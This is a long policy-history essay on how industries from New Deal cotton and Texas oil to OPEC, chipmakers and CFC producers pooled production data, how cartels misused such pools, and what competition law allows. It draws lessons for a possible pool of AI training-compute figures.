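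The cotton industry had the first code. It allowed two 40-hour shifts a week, and mills reported their machinery and hours to their trade association, the Cotton-Textile Institute. A mill's maximum output is the number of its machines times their speed times the hours they run, much as training compute is the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. The code limited only the hours, so a mill could still install faster looms, just as a developer under a compute cap can look for more efficient training methods. The limit also affected mills unequally. A cut from 80 hours to 60 would reduce the maximum output of a two-shift mill by a quarter but would not affect a mill with one shift.

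Such cuts soon followed. Successive volumes of the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* list orders limiting machine hours for cotton finishing and silk in December 1933, and temporary or further limits for carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods in early 1934. But in the autumn of 1933, according to an earlier volume, officials refused the industry's request to exempt tyre yarns and fabrics further from the limit on machine hours.

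Much of the burden fell on mill workers. North Carolina History Project's *Textile Strike of 1934* explains that the industry's committee, which had no worker or consumer members, cut the working week from 40 hours to 30, reducing weekly pay by 25%. Membership of the main textile union grew from 27,500 in 1932 to 270,000 in 1934. The union threatened to strike in June 1934 to stop another cut in hours and began planning a general strike in August.

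The Lumber Code Authority set production quotas to match expected consumption and distributed them through regional divisions. A sawmill could get a larger quota to fill an export order, but its division then subtracted the extra from the mill's later quotas. The code also fixed minimum prices. Although the hardwood branch had no fewer than 5,800 members, Time reported surprisingly little cheating in nearly a year, most of it on prices.

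### Why companies stopped complying

A company that broke its code risked a fine of up to $500 a day and six months in prison. It could also lose the Blue Eagle, an emblem that compliant companies displayed in their windows and advertisements. The government urged consumers to buy only from companies that had it, and the NRA's chief, Hugh Johnson, thought losing it was worse than "any puny fine".

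In Taylor and Klein's simplest model, a company complies if

θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ (D − C) + γ

B is the business a company would lose if it lost the Blue Eagle, F is the loss from fines and prison, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the company's estimates of the probability of each penalty. D − C is the extra profit from cheating, as in the detection-lag condition, and γ (gamma) is the cost of compliance, mostly higher wages. The official penalties never changed, but Taylor and Klein argue that companies overestimated the probabilities at first and lowered their estimates once they saw rivals cheat and go unpunished.

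By May 1935, the local offices of the National Recovery Administration (NRA) had handled 155,102 complaints and settled 88,872 that they judged valid through persuasion and threats. They sent 7,136 cases to Washington, and 564 reached the courts. If each of those 564 cases had ended in a $500 fine, the fines would have averaged less than $2 per complaint. The compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in protest in December 1933. It estimated that only 30% of local firms complied, although almost all of them displayed the Blue Eagle, the NRA's emblem of compliance.

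David Mason, who ran the Lumber Code Authority, described the same process. Most mills complied for many months because they feared the consequences if they didn't. A few broke the rules, went unpunished, and encouraged their neighbours to do the same. By June 1934 the code had little effect. That December, as *Minimum Prices Under Lumber and Timber Products Code are Suspended* reports, federal officials dropped the minimum prices, partly because some of the industry's divisions had asked them to. A history by SPIB, a southern pine grading body, calls the code unfair and destructive because mills complied with it so unevenly.

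Taylor and Klein looked for the Blue Eagle in 200 newspaper advertisements a week to track how much companies still valued it. It appeared in up to 44% of them in the autumn of 1933, around 22% by January 1934 and about 5% a year later. Complaints about trade practices rose as the emblem disappeared, with a correlation of −0.61. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with companies dropping the emblem because the codes were already failing.

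Barbara Alexander put more weight on differences in companies' costs. *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* (Alexander, 1997) used a case study, a formal model and census data to argue that these differences were a major source of the crisis. A limit that suits one company can ruin another, which then has a strong reason to break it. The two explanations are compatible, since the companies with the most to gain from cheating would also be the quickest to test whether anyone would punish them.

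Neighbours and competitors reported cheating in huge numbers, but the authorities did little about it, so monitoring was not the main failure in any of these cases. Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, studied 66 industries and found that output fell most where codes limited new capacity, set production quotas or required companies to file data with a central board. But filing data had an effect only in the early months, before compliance collapsed in the spring of 1934. Statistics helped these industries restrict output only as long as companies expected someone to act on them.

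### Did collusion outlive the codes?

The Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935 in *Schechter Poultry*. It held that Congress had given the president too much of its lawmaking power and had regulated business that was not interstate commerce. According to Neumann, Taylor and Taylor in *The Behavior of the Labor Market*, product and labour markets were relatively free of intervention for the next 22 months.

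The codes appear to have reduced production while they lasted. *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (Taylor, 2002) found that manufacturing output fell, as the traditional theory predicts, although some economists have suggested that cartels can expand output by making an industry more efficient. *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor, 2018) found that industries that already had trade associations were more successful at cutting output or raising prices. AI developers already have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum.

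It is harder to say whether companies kept colluding after 1935. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, estimated how concentrated an industry had to be before the profits of collusion outweighed the cost of organising it. This critical level was 60% in 1933, disappeared in 1935 and reappeared at 38% in 1937. The lower level suggests that companies in less concentrated industries could now collude too, perhaps because they had got to know each other and learned what each would accept.

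Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, could not reproduce this result. The shift disappeared when he used the same set of industries throughout. He also found that the average gap between price and cost did not differ between industries with and without codes. Only the provisions that had been easy to enforce seemed to matter after 1935.

But profit margins may be a poor test of collusion. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, studied individual macaroni plants and found no change in margins under the law. Prices, however, became less responsive to costs, varied less between plants and changed more slowly, all signs of collusion. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the codes reduced output while companies obeyed them, but only weak evidence that collusion continued after they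 ended.

An industry can restrict sales for decades when a government enforces the limits, as happened with sugar in the United States. In 1934, two years before the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute, the federal government introduced quotas on domestic sales and imports. Schmitz, Qi and Bridgman (2009), in *The Economic Performance of Cartels*, report that this legal cartel lasted until 1974, with widespread compliance. Its rules distorted production at each factory and where the industry was located.

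### Oil quotas in Texas

Drillers discovered the huge East Texas oilfield in October 1930, as demand was falling. Under the "rule of capture", oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Each owner therefore had to pump quickly or lose oil to the others. Crude had sold for about a dollar a barrel, but by the summer of 1931 some East Texas oil sold for ten cents.

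The Texas Railroad Commission, whose three elected members also regulated oil, tried to limit production in 1931. A federal court found that the commission was trying to support the price, which state law did not then allow. The governor sent in the National Guard to close the field. In 1932 the state legislature changed the definition of waste to include production beyond market demand, which gave the commission a legal basis for its quotas.

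Each month, the federal Bureau of Mines forecast the demand for each state's crude, and refiners and other buyers told the Texas Railroad Commission how much they meant to buy. The commission then held a hearing, set a production total for Texas and divided it among fields and wells. Because this was a state programme, producers who obeyed it had little to fear from antitrust law.

The commission could regulate wells but not shipments out of the state, and producers smuggled out large amounts of "hot oil", pumped above their quotas. Congress first addressed this in the National Industrial Recovery Act, but the Supreme Court struck down the relevant section in January 1935. Within weeks, Congress replaced it with the Connally Hot Oil Act, which banned interstate shipment of oil produced above a state's limits. A few days before the Act became law, a group of oil states had signed a compact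 to coordinate their conservation policies. The compact expressly stated that its purpose was not to fix prices.

Parts of the conservation case for the quotas were strong. Gas or water pressure pushes oil up through a reservoir, and if owners pump too quickly, the pressure falls and much of the oil stays in the ground. Owners racing to pump first also drilled far more wells than they needed and stored oil in open pits, where it evaporated or caught fire. Low prices could also waste oil, because owners abandoned small wells that were often too expensive to reopen.

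The price-support case began with the damage that cheap oil did to producers, their employees and a state that relied on oil taxes. On this view, steady prices were the main aim, and conservation was the argument the courts would accept. Prices did become steadier. Crude averaged about 65 cents a barrel nationally in 1931, about a dollar in 1934, and between 97 cents and $1.18 in each of the next six years. Recovery from the Depression explains some of the increase, but recovery alone would not have kept prices so stable while new fields kept opening.

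Later decisions suggest that conservation was the lesser motive. In 1962 the commission let most of the wells under its quotas produce at their permitted rate for only about eight days a month, because buyers wanted no more Texas oil at the going price. It exempted small, high-cost wells and restricted the ones that were cheapest to run, which raised the cost of producing the same amount of oil. The limits held down output until 1972, when demand had grown enough for the commission to let wells run at their full permitted rate. The economist Gary Libecap called the system a cartel in the title of his 1989 history, *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*.

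### OPEC and its outside estimates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) lists stabilising oil prices among the aims in its statute. Its members are governments, which first agreed limits on their production in 1982. They set the limits together, and no court or agency can enforce them.

Each OPEC government knows how much oil it pumps, but has a reason to underreport when it exceeds its quota. In the mid-1980s OPEC hired a Dutch accounting firm to inspect members' records. According to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1991), the auditors did not get the access they had been promised and had trouble even getting visas to some countries.

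OPEC therefore came to rely on what it calls secondary sources, such as trade publications and consultancies that estimate production from tanker movements, refinery data and industry contacts. Its monthly market report prints these estimates next to the members' own figures. OPEC and its partners, including Russia, use an average of the outside estimates to check who has kept to a production agreement. They also choose whose estimates to include. In 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents oil-consuming countries, and in 2025 they dropped the US Energy Information Administration.

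Better figures have not solved the problem of enforcement. To keep prices up while others exceeded their quotas, Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up and increased production, and the price of crude fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 by the middle of 1986. Economists' models predict this kind of punishment, but it came after years of fairly open cheating and also cost Saudi Arabia a great deal. More recently, countries that exceed their limits have promised to make up for it with deeper cuts later, but have often been slow to do so.

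AI developers could likewise check on one another without a pool if outside estimates were good enough. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are still far too uncertain to police an agreed limit. Tanker tracking made oil exports easier to estimate, and satellite images of data centres or records of their power use could do the same for compute. If those estimates became good enough, a rule against pooling would remove only part of the risk of collusion.

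### Private cartels with statistics offices

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company, entered the market in 1991 and drove the price down. In 1992 it began meeting with its Asian competitors, led by Ajinomoto of Japan, to fix prices. The cartel had five members.

At first the lysine producers agreed on prices but not on how much each would sell. Prices rose in the second half of 1992, then slumped in the spring of 1993. Later that year the companies added sales quotas. They used a trade association as cover for their meetings and reported their monthly sales through it. An Ajinomoto executive compiled the figures to show each company's sales against its quota. A company that had sold too much by the end of the year was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold too little. These purchases removed most of the gain from overselling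 without a price war. Prices recovered, and the arrangement lasted until FBI agents raided ADM's offices in June 1995. Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive, had been recording the meetings for the FBI.

ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid $100 million, of which $70 million was for lysine and the rest for a similar cartel in citric acid. Three of its executives went to prison. The European Commission fined the five lysine producers a total of about €110 million in 2000. The producers' sales reports would have looked much like ordinary trade statistics without the list of quotas that the companies compared them against.

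AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, provided this kind of administration to producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics and rubber, whose cartel ran from 1971 to 1999. It collected their sales figures, calculated how far each company had deviated from its agreed market share and kept the original agreement in its safe. It printed the market shares on coloured paper that members could not take from meetings, and it repaid their travel costs to keep the trips out of their accounts. Stigler had warned that output records would expose an illegal cartel, and AC-Treuhand's clients dealt with this risk by keeping the records at its office.

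AC-Treuhand did similar work for makers of heat stabilisers, which keep plastics from breaking down when heated. It organised meetings, supplied sales data and offered to mediate when members disagreed. The European Commission had fined the firm €1,000 in the peroxides case, but in 2009 imposed two fines of €174,000 each. AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have restricted its own competition because it neither made nor sold heat stabilisers. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in October 2015 because the firm had played an essential part in the cartel and knew what its services were for. A company that administers a pool can therefore break European competition law without selling the product concerned.

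It is hard to tell how far AC-Treuhand's clients raised prices. The Commission did not have to prove any effect, because European law prohibits agreements whose object is to fix prices or share markets. The cartels' long duration does not prove that they always worked, but companies are unlikely to have paid an outside office for decades to compare their sales with secret quotas if the comparison was useless to them.

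### What separated public purpose from price support?

We can learn more from what caused the organisers to tighten or loosen output limits, and from whether anyone outside the group could have stopped them, than from their stated purpose, which was a poor guide.

| Limit | Announced purpose | What it followed | Who outside could reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton machine hours | Recovery and employment | Stocks and orders | National Recovery Administration |
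| Lumber quotas | Recovery and forest conservation | Expected consumption | National Recovery Administration |
| Texas oil quotas | Preventing waste | Buyers' plans and federal forecasts | Courts and legislature |
| OPEC quotas | Stable prices | Demand and prices | Nobody |
| Lysine sales quotas | None, since it was secret | Agreed market shares | Nobody |

A limit meant to protect oil reservoirs should depend on their geology, not on demand for oil. Texas's limits moved mainly with demand, as one would expect if price was the main concern. The same test could apply to a cap on training compute. If developers adopted one for safety, they should change it when they learn something about the risks or improve their safeguards, and weak sales should not affect it.

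Public officials took part in controlling the output of cotton, lumber and Texas oil, but the people who set the limits, or closely supervised them, still had more reason to listen to producers than to those who bore the cost. The cotton committee left out both workers and consumers. The NRA could reject a code, but it had too little time to examine most of them. The Railroad Commission had ample time and expertise, but its members were elected in a state that depended on oil, while many of the people who paid for the oil lived elsewhere.

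Texas could have met its conservation aim more directly by having the owners of each oilfield run it as a single unit and share the proceeds. Nobody would then gain by racing to pump, and the owners could choose a rate that protected the reservoir without any statewide quota. Many economists and engineers favoured this, but Texas only allowed owners to do it voluntarily and never gave the commission a general power to require it.

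## Which industry bodies have collected production data for oversight, and how did they limit misuse?

Most trade statistics, unlike the lysine producers' sales reports, have nothing to do with a cartel. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, power companies and chipmakers have sent figures on their operations to a common collector, in some cases for decades. These industries found workable ways to keep each company's figures from the others. They had more trouble keeping the largest companies in voluntary schemes and finding out what non-members were doing.

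### Accountants and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. To test this, atmospheric scientists needed to know how much of each gas the manufacturers had made and how much had escaped. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, asked an accounting firm to collect the figures as part of its research programme on CFCs.

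CFC producers sent their questionnaires directly to the accountants, Alexander Grant & Company, who added up the answers and released only totals. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 reporting companies but doesn't give any company's output. It covers annual production of the two main CFCs since 1931 and recent sales by use. The 1981 figures were ready in August 1982 and went to a United Nations committee on the ozone layer.

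The breakdown by use mattered because a spray can releases its gas quickly, while a refrigerator or a sealed foam panel can hold it for years. Members' sales of the two gases for aerosols fell by almost half between 1976 and 1981, from 953 million pounds to 489 million, while sales for refrigeration grew. Scientists who knew only total production would have misjudged how much gas was reaching the air. A pool of AI compute data would likewise need to separate compute used for training from compute used to serve customers.

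The accountants did not try to verify the answers. They asked each company to estimate its own probable error and combined the estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gave an error of just over 1% for cumulative production since 1931. The method assumes that companies' errors are independent. Twenty equal companies, each uncertain by 5%, would have a combined error of about 1.1% under that assumption, but 5% if they all erred in the same direction.

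Non-members were a much larger source of uncertainty.

| CFC-12 production, million pounds | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 976.2 | 774.5 |
| Four companies in India and Argentina | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Other countries (estimated) | 63.9 | 213.5 |
| Reporting companies' share of the total | 94% | 78% |

The pool's coverage seems to have fallen by 16 percentage points in seven years, but most of that fall depends on an assumption about Soviet growth. The Soviet Union had published production figures for 1968 to 1975, which showed growth of 18% a year. The survey assumed that this growth continued, added 15% for the rest of Eastern Europe, and counted China's output as zero. If Soviet growth had slowed to 5% a year after 1975, the other countries would have made about 106 million pounds in 1981, and the members' share would have been 88%. The members knew their own output to within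 a few per cent, but could only guess their share of world output.

Most governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The major producers then formed the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which took over the survey and extended it to other chemicals. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* (1997) covers nine fluorocarbons, including some CFC substitutes.

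The survey was slow to include new products. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1994* was the first edition to include production figures for two important substitutes, HCFC-141b and HFC-134a, with data going back to 1990. By 1994 companies were already making 81,231 tonnes of HCFC-141b and 50,400 tonnes of HFC-134a. When a product has only two or three makers, each can infer a lot about the others' output from the total, which may explain the delay. An AI pool might be equally slow to add a new kind of training to its form if only one or two developers were using it.

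AFEAS also inherited the problem that some producers weren't members. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop most CFC production by 1996 but gave developing countries until 2010. Production therefore shifted towards countries such as China and India, where most factory owners didn't belong to AFEAS. Its surveys ended in the late 2000s.

### Compulsory reports and a check from the air

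The Montreal Protocol requires governments to report to its secretariat, within nine months of the end of each year, how much of every controlled chemical their countries produced, imported and exported. Every UN member state has ratified the Protocol, so its data have no gap like the one left by the missing Soviet producers.

A government needs figures from individual companies to meet this duty and to enforce its own limits. An accountant's total wouldn't show which company had exceeded its limit. The United States is cutting its production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate, by 85% by 2036. Companies must report electronically to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits what each may produce or import. According to EPA's *Expanded HFC Data*, whoever submits the figures certifies that they are true, accurate and complete,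 and the agency reviews them and publishes detailed results.

Compulsory reporting did not prevent cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They detected the rise by measuring the air, without access to any company's records. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action against illegal producers.

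They have since found other gaps. *F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes rising emissions of several fluorinated gases and carbon tetrachloride that known sources cannot explain. Most of these substances are raw materials, intermediates or by-products of chemical production. The industry's 1981 survey had left out CFCs that companies used as raw materials for other chemicals, and the Protocol's production limits also exclude chemicals used up in this way. AI laws that don't count the compute developers use to generate training data have a comparable gap. A pool that copied the legal definition would omit that compute too, even if its members reported honestly.

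### Power stations

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. It grew out of a voluntary council of power companies, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has supervised it since 2006. Its Generating Availability Data System (GADS) records each power unit's capacity and output, and when and why equipment failed. Engineers use the records to estimate how often plants of a given type break down and how much spare capacity the grid needs.

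The industry set up GADS in 1982 as a voluntary scheme, building on records dating from 1963. In 2010 NERC appointed a task force to review it. MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies, reports that the task force found data missing on newer units and technologies. These gaps mattered because planners would increasingly depend on such plants. According to NERC's *Generating Availability Data System*, the industry was expecting an unprecedented shift from coal to gas and variable sources such as wind.

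NERC proposed compulsory reporting in March 2011 and gave companies 45 days to comment. It then conceded that owners would have to supply only nine items of design data and that smaller plants would get an extra year to prepare, according to its *GADS Data Request Comments and Responses* (2011). Reporting became compulsory in 2012 for units of at least 50 megawatts and in 2013 for those of at least 20. According to NERC's current *GADS Data Reporting Instructions*, reporting covers more than 8,000 units and over 90% of generating capacity in the United States and Canada.

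Even a compulsory scheme can lag behind new technology. NERC's *GADS Data Request* (2021) proposed adding solar plants of at least 20 megawatts. When solar reporting began in January 2024, only plants of at least 100 megawatts had to report, according to NERC's *Generating Availability Data System (GADS)*. By then, solar power had been growing quickly for more than a decade.

Outage data is commercially sensitive because a power company that knows a rival's plant will be out of service next week can expect less competition and may raise its price. GADS reduces this danger by collecting data on past outages, with reports originally due 30 days after each quarter. NERC also keeps the records of individual units confidential and publishes averages for groups of similar plants. The system's scope is also limited. According to a NERC training course (2023), it covers only the reliability, availability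 and maintainability of equipment, not decisions about which plants to run.

FERC's rulemaking *Availability of Certain North American Electric Reliability Corporation Databases to the Commission* addressed whether the commission should have direct access to GADS and two similar databases. FERC gave itself continuing, non-public access to their data on American facilities only in 2016, a decade after it became NERC's supervisor. A government that relied on an AI industry body for compute figures could avoid this delay by settling its right to see the underlying data before companies began reporting.

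### Monthly chip sales

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) has collected chipmakers' sales figures since 1984. Members use an online form to report the value and number of chips they have sold each month. The figures go to outside firms that WSTS calls data collection agents, one for Europe, one for Japan, and one for the Americas and the rest of Asia. According to WSTS's *Partners*, the agents look for gaps and implausible numbers, ask the company about anything odd, and pass on only regional totals. The American agent combines the totals and adds estimates for companies that do not take part. The Japanese agent belongs to Grant Thornton, the same international network as the accountants who collected the CFC figures.

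WSTS itself never receives a member's sales figures, according to WSTS's *Information Management*. Its board consists of people from member companies, so this rule protects each member from its competitors as well as from outsiders. It also means that WSTS could not pass individual members' figures to a regulator.

Members that submit their figures on time receive in return a report on more than 150 products in four regions, according to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. In a membership presentation, WSTS (2026) promises the results within four weeks of the end of the month. Annual fees range from $450 for the smallest companies to a negligible $26,000 for those with more than $10 billion in revenue.

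At meetings, WSTS members may discuss past price trends but not future prices, production capacity or any individual company's business. The twice-yearly forecast fits awkwardly with these rules. Members submit their expectations for the market over the next four years, then meet to agree on a consensus. WSTS advertises these meetings as a chance to hear how others in the industry see future conditions, but its antitrust rules forbid members to exchange expectations or discuss the balance of supply and demand. Six AI developers would find it even harder to discuss the market without hinting at their own plans, because their chip orders make up a large part of the demand for computing capacity.

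A well-run pool does not stop its members from colluding outside it. WSTS's current members include Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Micron, which all took part in the DRAM cartel. The European Commission's case against that cartel rested on direct contacts between the companies, not on published statistics.

WSTS has struggled to keep large members. WSTS Japan Council's *WSTS 2011年秋季半導体市場予測について* (2011) reports a membership of 62 companies, and WSTS then claimed to cover more than 75% of the world market. Early in 2012, Intel, which accounted for about a sixth of world chip sales, left together with its main competitor, AMD. *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* quotes an Intel spokesman as saying only that the scheme was "no longer a fit for us".

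Intel and AMD may also have left because they sold most of the world's microprocessors for personal computers, so each could subtract its own sales from the WSTS total and closely estimate the other's. *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, looked for a way to report microprocessor sales that both companies would be comfortable with. Neither had returned by March 2026, when WSTS's *Member Companies* listed 49 members. Nvidia, Broadcom and Qualcomm were also missing from the list. The best-known statistics on the chip industry therefore rely on estimates for Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI.

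Those estimates are probably good enough for most users, since publicly listed companies must publish their revenue every quarter. Privately owned AI developers don't have to, and even listed ones rarely disclose how much compute they used for a particular training run. If a compute pool lost its largest member, it would have much less public information from which to estimate the missing figures.

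### Why SICAS stopped

Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) collected data on production rather than sales, which makes it the closest of these schemes to a compute pool. It began in 1994 with the support of five trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Members reported how many silicon wafers their factories could process in a week and how many they started. Dividing the second figure by the first gives utilisation, and the calculation for a cluster of AI chips is similar.

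SICAS (2009) describes how its 27 members sent their figures each quarter to outside collectors, who forwarded them to a central collector. Everyone else, including the members, saw only the published world totals. Companies measured capacity as if factories ran 24 hours a day, every day of the year. They left out production they had contracted to other companies, so that two members would not count the same wafers. The results for the second quarter of 2009 were published on 18 August, seven weeks after the quarter ended, and were free to the public. Utilisation for integrated circuits had risen from 56.8% to 77.8% in three months as the industry recovered from the financial crisis.

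World totals concealed individual companies' figures well enough in broad categories. But SICAS also gave separate figures for foundries, which make chips that other companies have designed. Two Taiwanese companies dominated that business. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) puts 2010 revenue at $13.3 billion for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and $4.0 billion for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). UMC could estimate TSMC's capacity by subtracting its own from the foundry total.

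TSMC, UMC and the memory-chip maker Nanya stopped reporting in 2011. TSMC considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each generation of technology, to be trade secrets, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012). It still published its overall utilisation every quarter, so it objected only to sharing the detail. UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry still in the survey. Its spokesman said the results "would have reflected a data pool of one".

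In February 2012 the SIA announced it would discontinue the report because of changes in participation. Bill McClean, an industry analyst, estimated that coverage had fallen from 88% of world capacity in the 1990s to 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left, and then to 57%. If he was right, SICAS lost more coverage to the growth of companies outside the survey than to the departures. But the departures did more immediate damage, because they made the new figures impossible to compare with the old ones in most categories.

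SICAS failed because the companies with the most capacity had the least to gain from it, just as the largest sugar refiners had the least to gain from the Sugar Institute's sales figures. There is no evidence in this account that it ended because members used it to collude or because a competition authority objected. The administrator seems to have kept all the members' data confidential.

Outside estimates have replaced only part of what SICAS provided. Jewell (2014) wrote in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* that reliable figures on world capacity had not been available since SICAS ended. SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, now sells the *World Fab Forecast*, a database of more than 1,000 chip factories. It gives each factory's capacity, product type and technology, with forecasts through the following year. The database is far more detailed than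 the SICAS data and names TSMC and UMC, which left SICAS to protect their secrets, but it relies on SEMI's estimates rather than the companies' own reports.

### Compulsory sharing in the EU chemicals industry

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, in force since 2007, requires competitors to share some safety data but limits what else they can exchange. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Companies that register the same substance normally submit safety data jointly, and they must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals so that nobody repeats them. Those who did not pay for a test must contribute to its cost. Article 25 prohibits the companies from exchanging information about production capacity, production or sales volumes, import volumes or market shares.

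Each company therefore reports its tonnage to the agency separately. Sometimes the group needs a combined figure, for example to estimate how much of a substance reaches rivers or to split the cost of the tests according to volume. In its guidance on data sharing, the agency recommends using an independent trustee for this. The companies send their tonnages to the trustee in confidence and receive a total or a range.

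Suppose three companies make 40, 300 and 900 tonnes. If a trustee gave them the exact total of 1,240 tonnes, the largest company could work out that its two competitors made 340 tonnes between them, and could track that figure from year to year. If the trustee said only that the total was above 1,000 tonnes, the companies would learn very little, and the answer might still be enough for the risk assessment.

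AC-Treuhand also kept its clients' figures confidential, so using an outside office is not much of a safeguard in itself. A REACH trustee differs because it answers a specific question arising from a legal duty, and the agency separately receives every company's tonnage. An AI pool could use trustees in the same way for shared safety research. For example, if developers wanted to split the cost of a joint testing programme according to their compute, a trustee could calculate each bill without showing anyone the figures behind it.

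REACH requires companies to register, but reviews found that many registrations lacked important safety data. The agency originally had to check at least 5% of registrations in each tonnage band for compliance, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020, after these reviews. The checks mostly concern safety data, which are harder to produce than a tonnage figure, but a regulator that receives compute reports would also need to budget for inspecting them.

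### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The older pools had many more participants than an AI pool would, and the voluntary ones still struggled with coverage.

| Scheme | Participants | Coverage | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC survey for 1981 | 20 companies | About 93% of CFC-11 and 78% of CFC-12, partly estimated | Results after eight months |
| WSTS | 62 companies in 2011, 49 in 2026 | Over 75% of sales before Intel left | Results within four weeks |
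| SICAS | 27 companies in 2009 | 88% of capacity in the 1990s, 57% at the end | Results after about seven weeks |
| GADS | Owners of more than 8,000 units | Over 90% of capacity | Reports originally due 30 days after each quarter |

If the Frontier Model Forum published totals for its six members, it would face much the same problem as SICAS did with its foundries, particularly if one or two developers had most of the compute. One member's departure could also remove a large part of the data and leave the remaining members more exposed. UMC left SICAS for this reason after TSMC did.

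A pool run by the Forum would leave out xAI and the Chinese developers, among others, and its estimates for them would become inaccurate much faster than those for CFCs. The survey's assumption about Soviet growth could have made its figure for other countries twice the true value, but only after six years. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year. If the pool assumed fivefold growth for non-members and the true rate was fourfold, its estimate of their compute would be almost twice the true value after three years. It would need new evidence about non-members every year, perhaps from their electricity use or chip purchases.

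A regulator would also want individual companies' figures, which most of these pools were designed not to provide. Atmospheric scientists needed only the total amount of gas, and industry planners could use market totals. But to know which developer is about to start an unusually large training run, a regulator needs that developer's own figures, just as the EPA needs a company's figures to enforce its limit. If the administrator deletes individual figures or is barred from releasing them, the pool can inform the public about trends but can't support this kind of oversight.

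GADS is the most useful precedent for combining an industry body with compulsory reporting. NERC kept its technical role after reporting became compulsory, and companies helped decide which data were worth collecting. Unlike WSTS, a compulsory AI pool would not need to reward its members for reporting, so it could collect their data without giving any back.

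## When does competition law forbid rivals to exchange production data?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union does not ban outright a pool that returns figures to its members. Whether such a pool is lawful depends on what the figures reveal and how the members use them. The legal risk is fairly low if the pool returns nothing to its members.

A data exchange can break the law by serving a cartel, as the lysine producers' sales reports did. It can also break the law by weakening competition on its own, even if the companies have agreed only to share data. American agencies have rarely sued on the second ground alone, according to *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. But the second ground is the more likely charge against a compute pool that developers set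 up in good faith.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement.

### Hardwood, flooring and cement

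The American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association ran an "Open Competition Plan" for 365 companies, which owned about 5% of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood. Each company sent in copies of its orders and invoices every day and reported its production and stocks every month, all of which the association could audit. Only members that reported received the association's weekly list of every sale, with the price and the buyer's name, and its monthly summary of what each member had produced.

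The written plan covered only past transactions, but the association's manager of statistics, F. R. Gadd, also asked members how much they expected to produce in the next two months and whether they planned to shut down. He circulated the answers with his own forecasts, and members discussed them at 49 meetings in just over a year. Gadd warned in one report that "Overproduction will spell disaster", and a speaker at one meeting called it suicidal to run a mill day and night. Several members wrote to Gadd that the plan had helped them charge more.

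The U.S. Supreme Court condemned the plan in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). Prices for some grades of oak had almost quadrupled in 1919. The members blamed wet weather and a general rise in prices. The majority accepted that these might have played some part but concluded that the plan had contributed greatly to the increase. Although nobody had proved an explicit agreement on prices or output, the majority inferred a common purpose from the detail of the reports, the constant warnings against overproduction and the members' own letters.

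The association had sent copies of its reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, and had opened its district meetings to the public. The plan was still ruled unlawful. A compute pool could not make an unlawful exchange lawful by sending a regulator the same reports it sends its members.

Three justices dissented. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that he had supposed the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge". Louis Brandeis pointed out that the government already published production and stock figures for grain, cotton, coal and oil. It published none for hardwood, so small, remote mills knew less about the market than city dealers and large producers with their own statistics offices.

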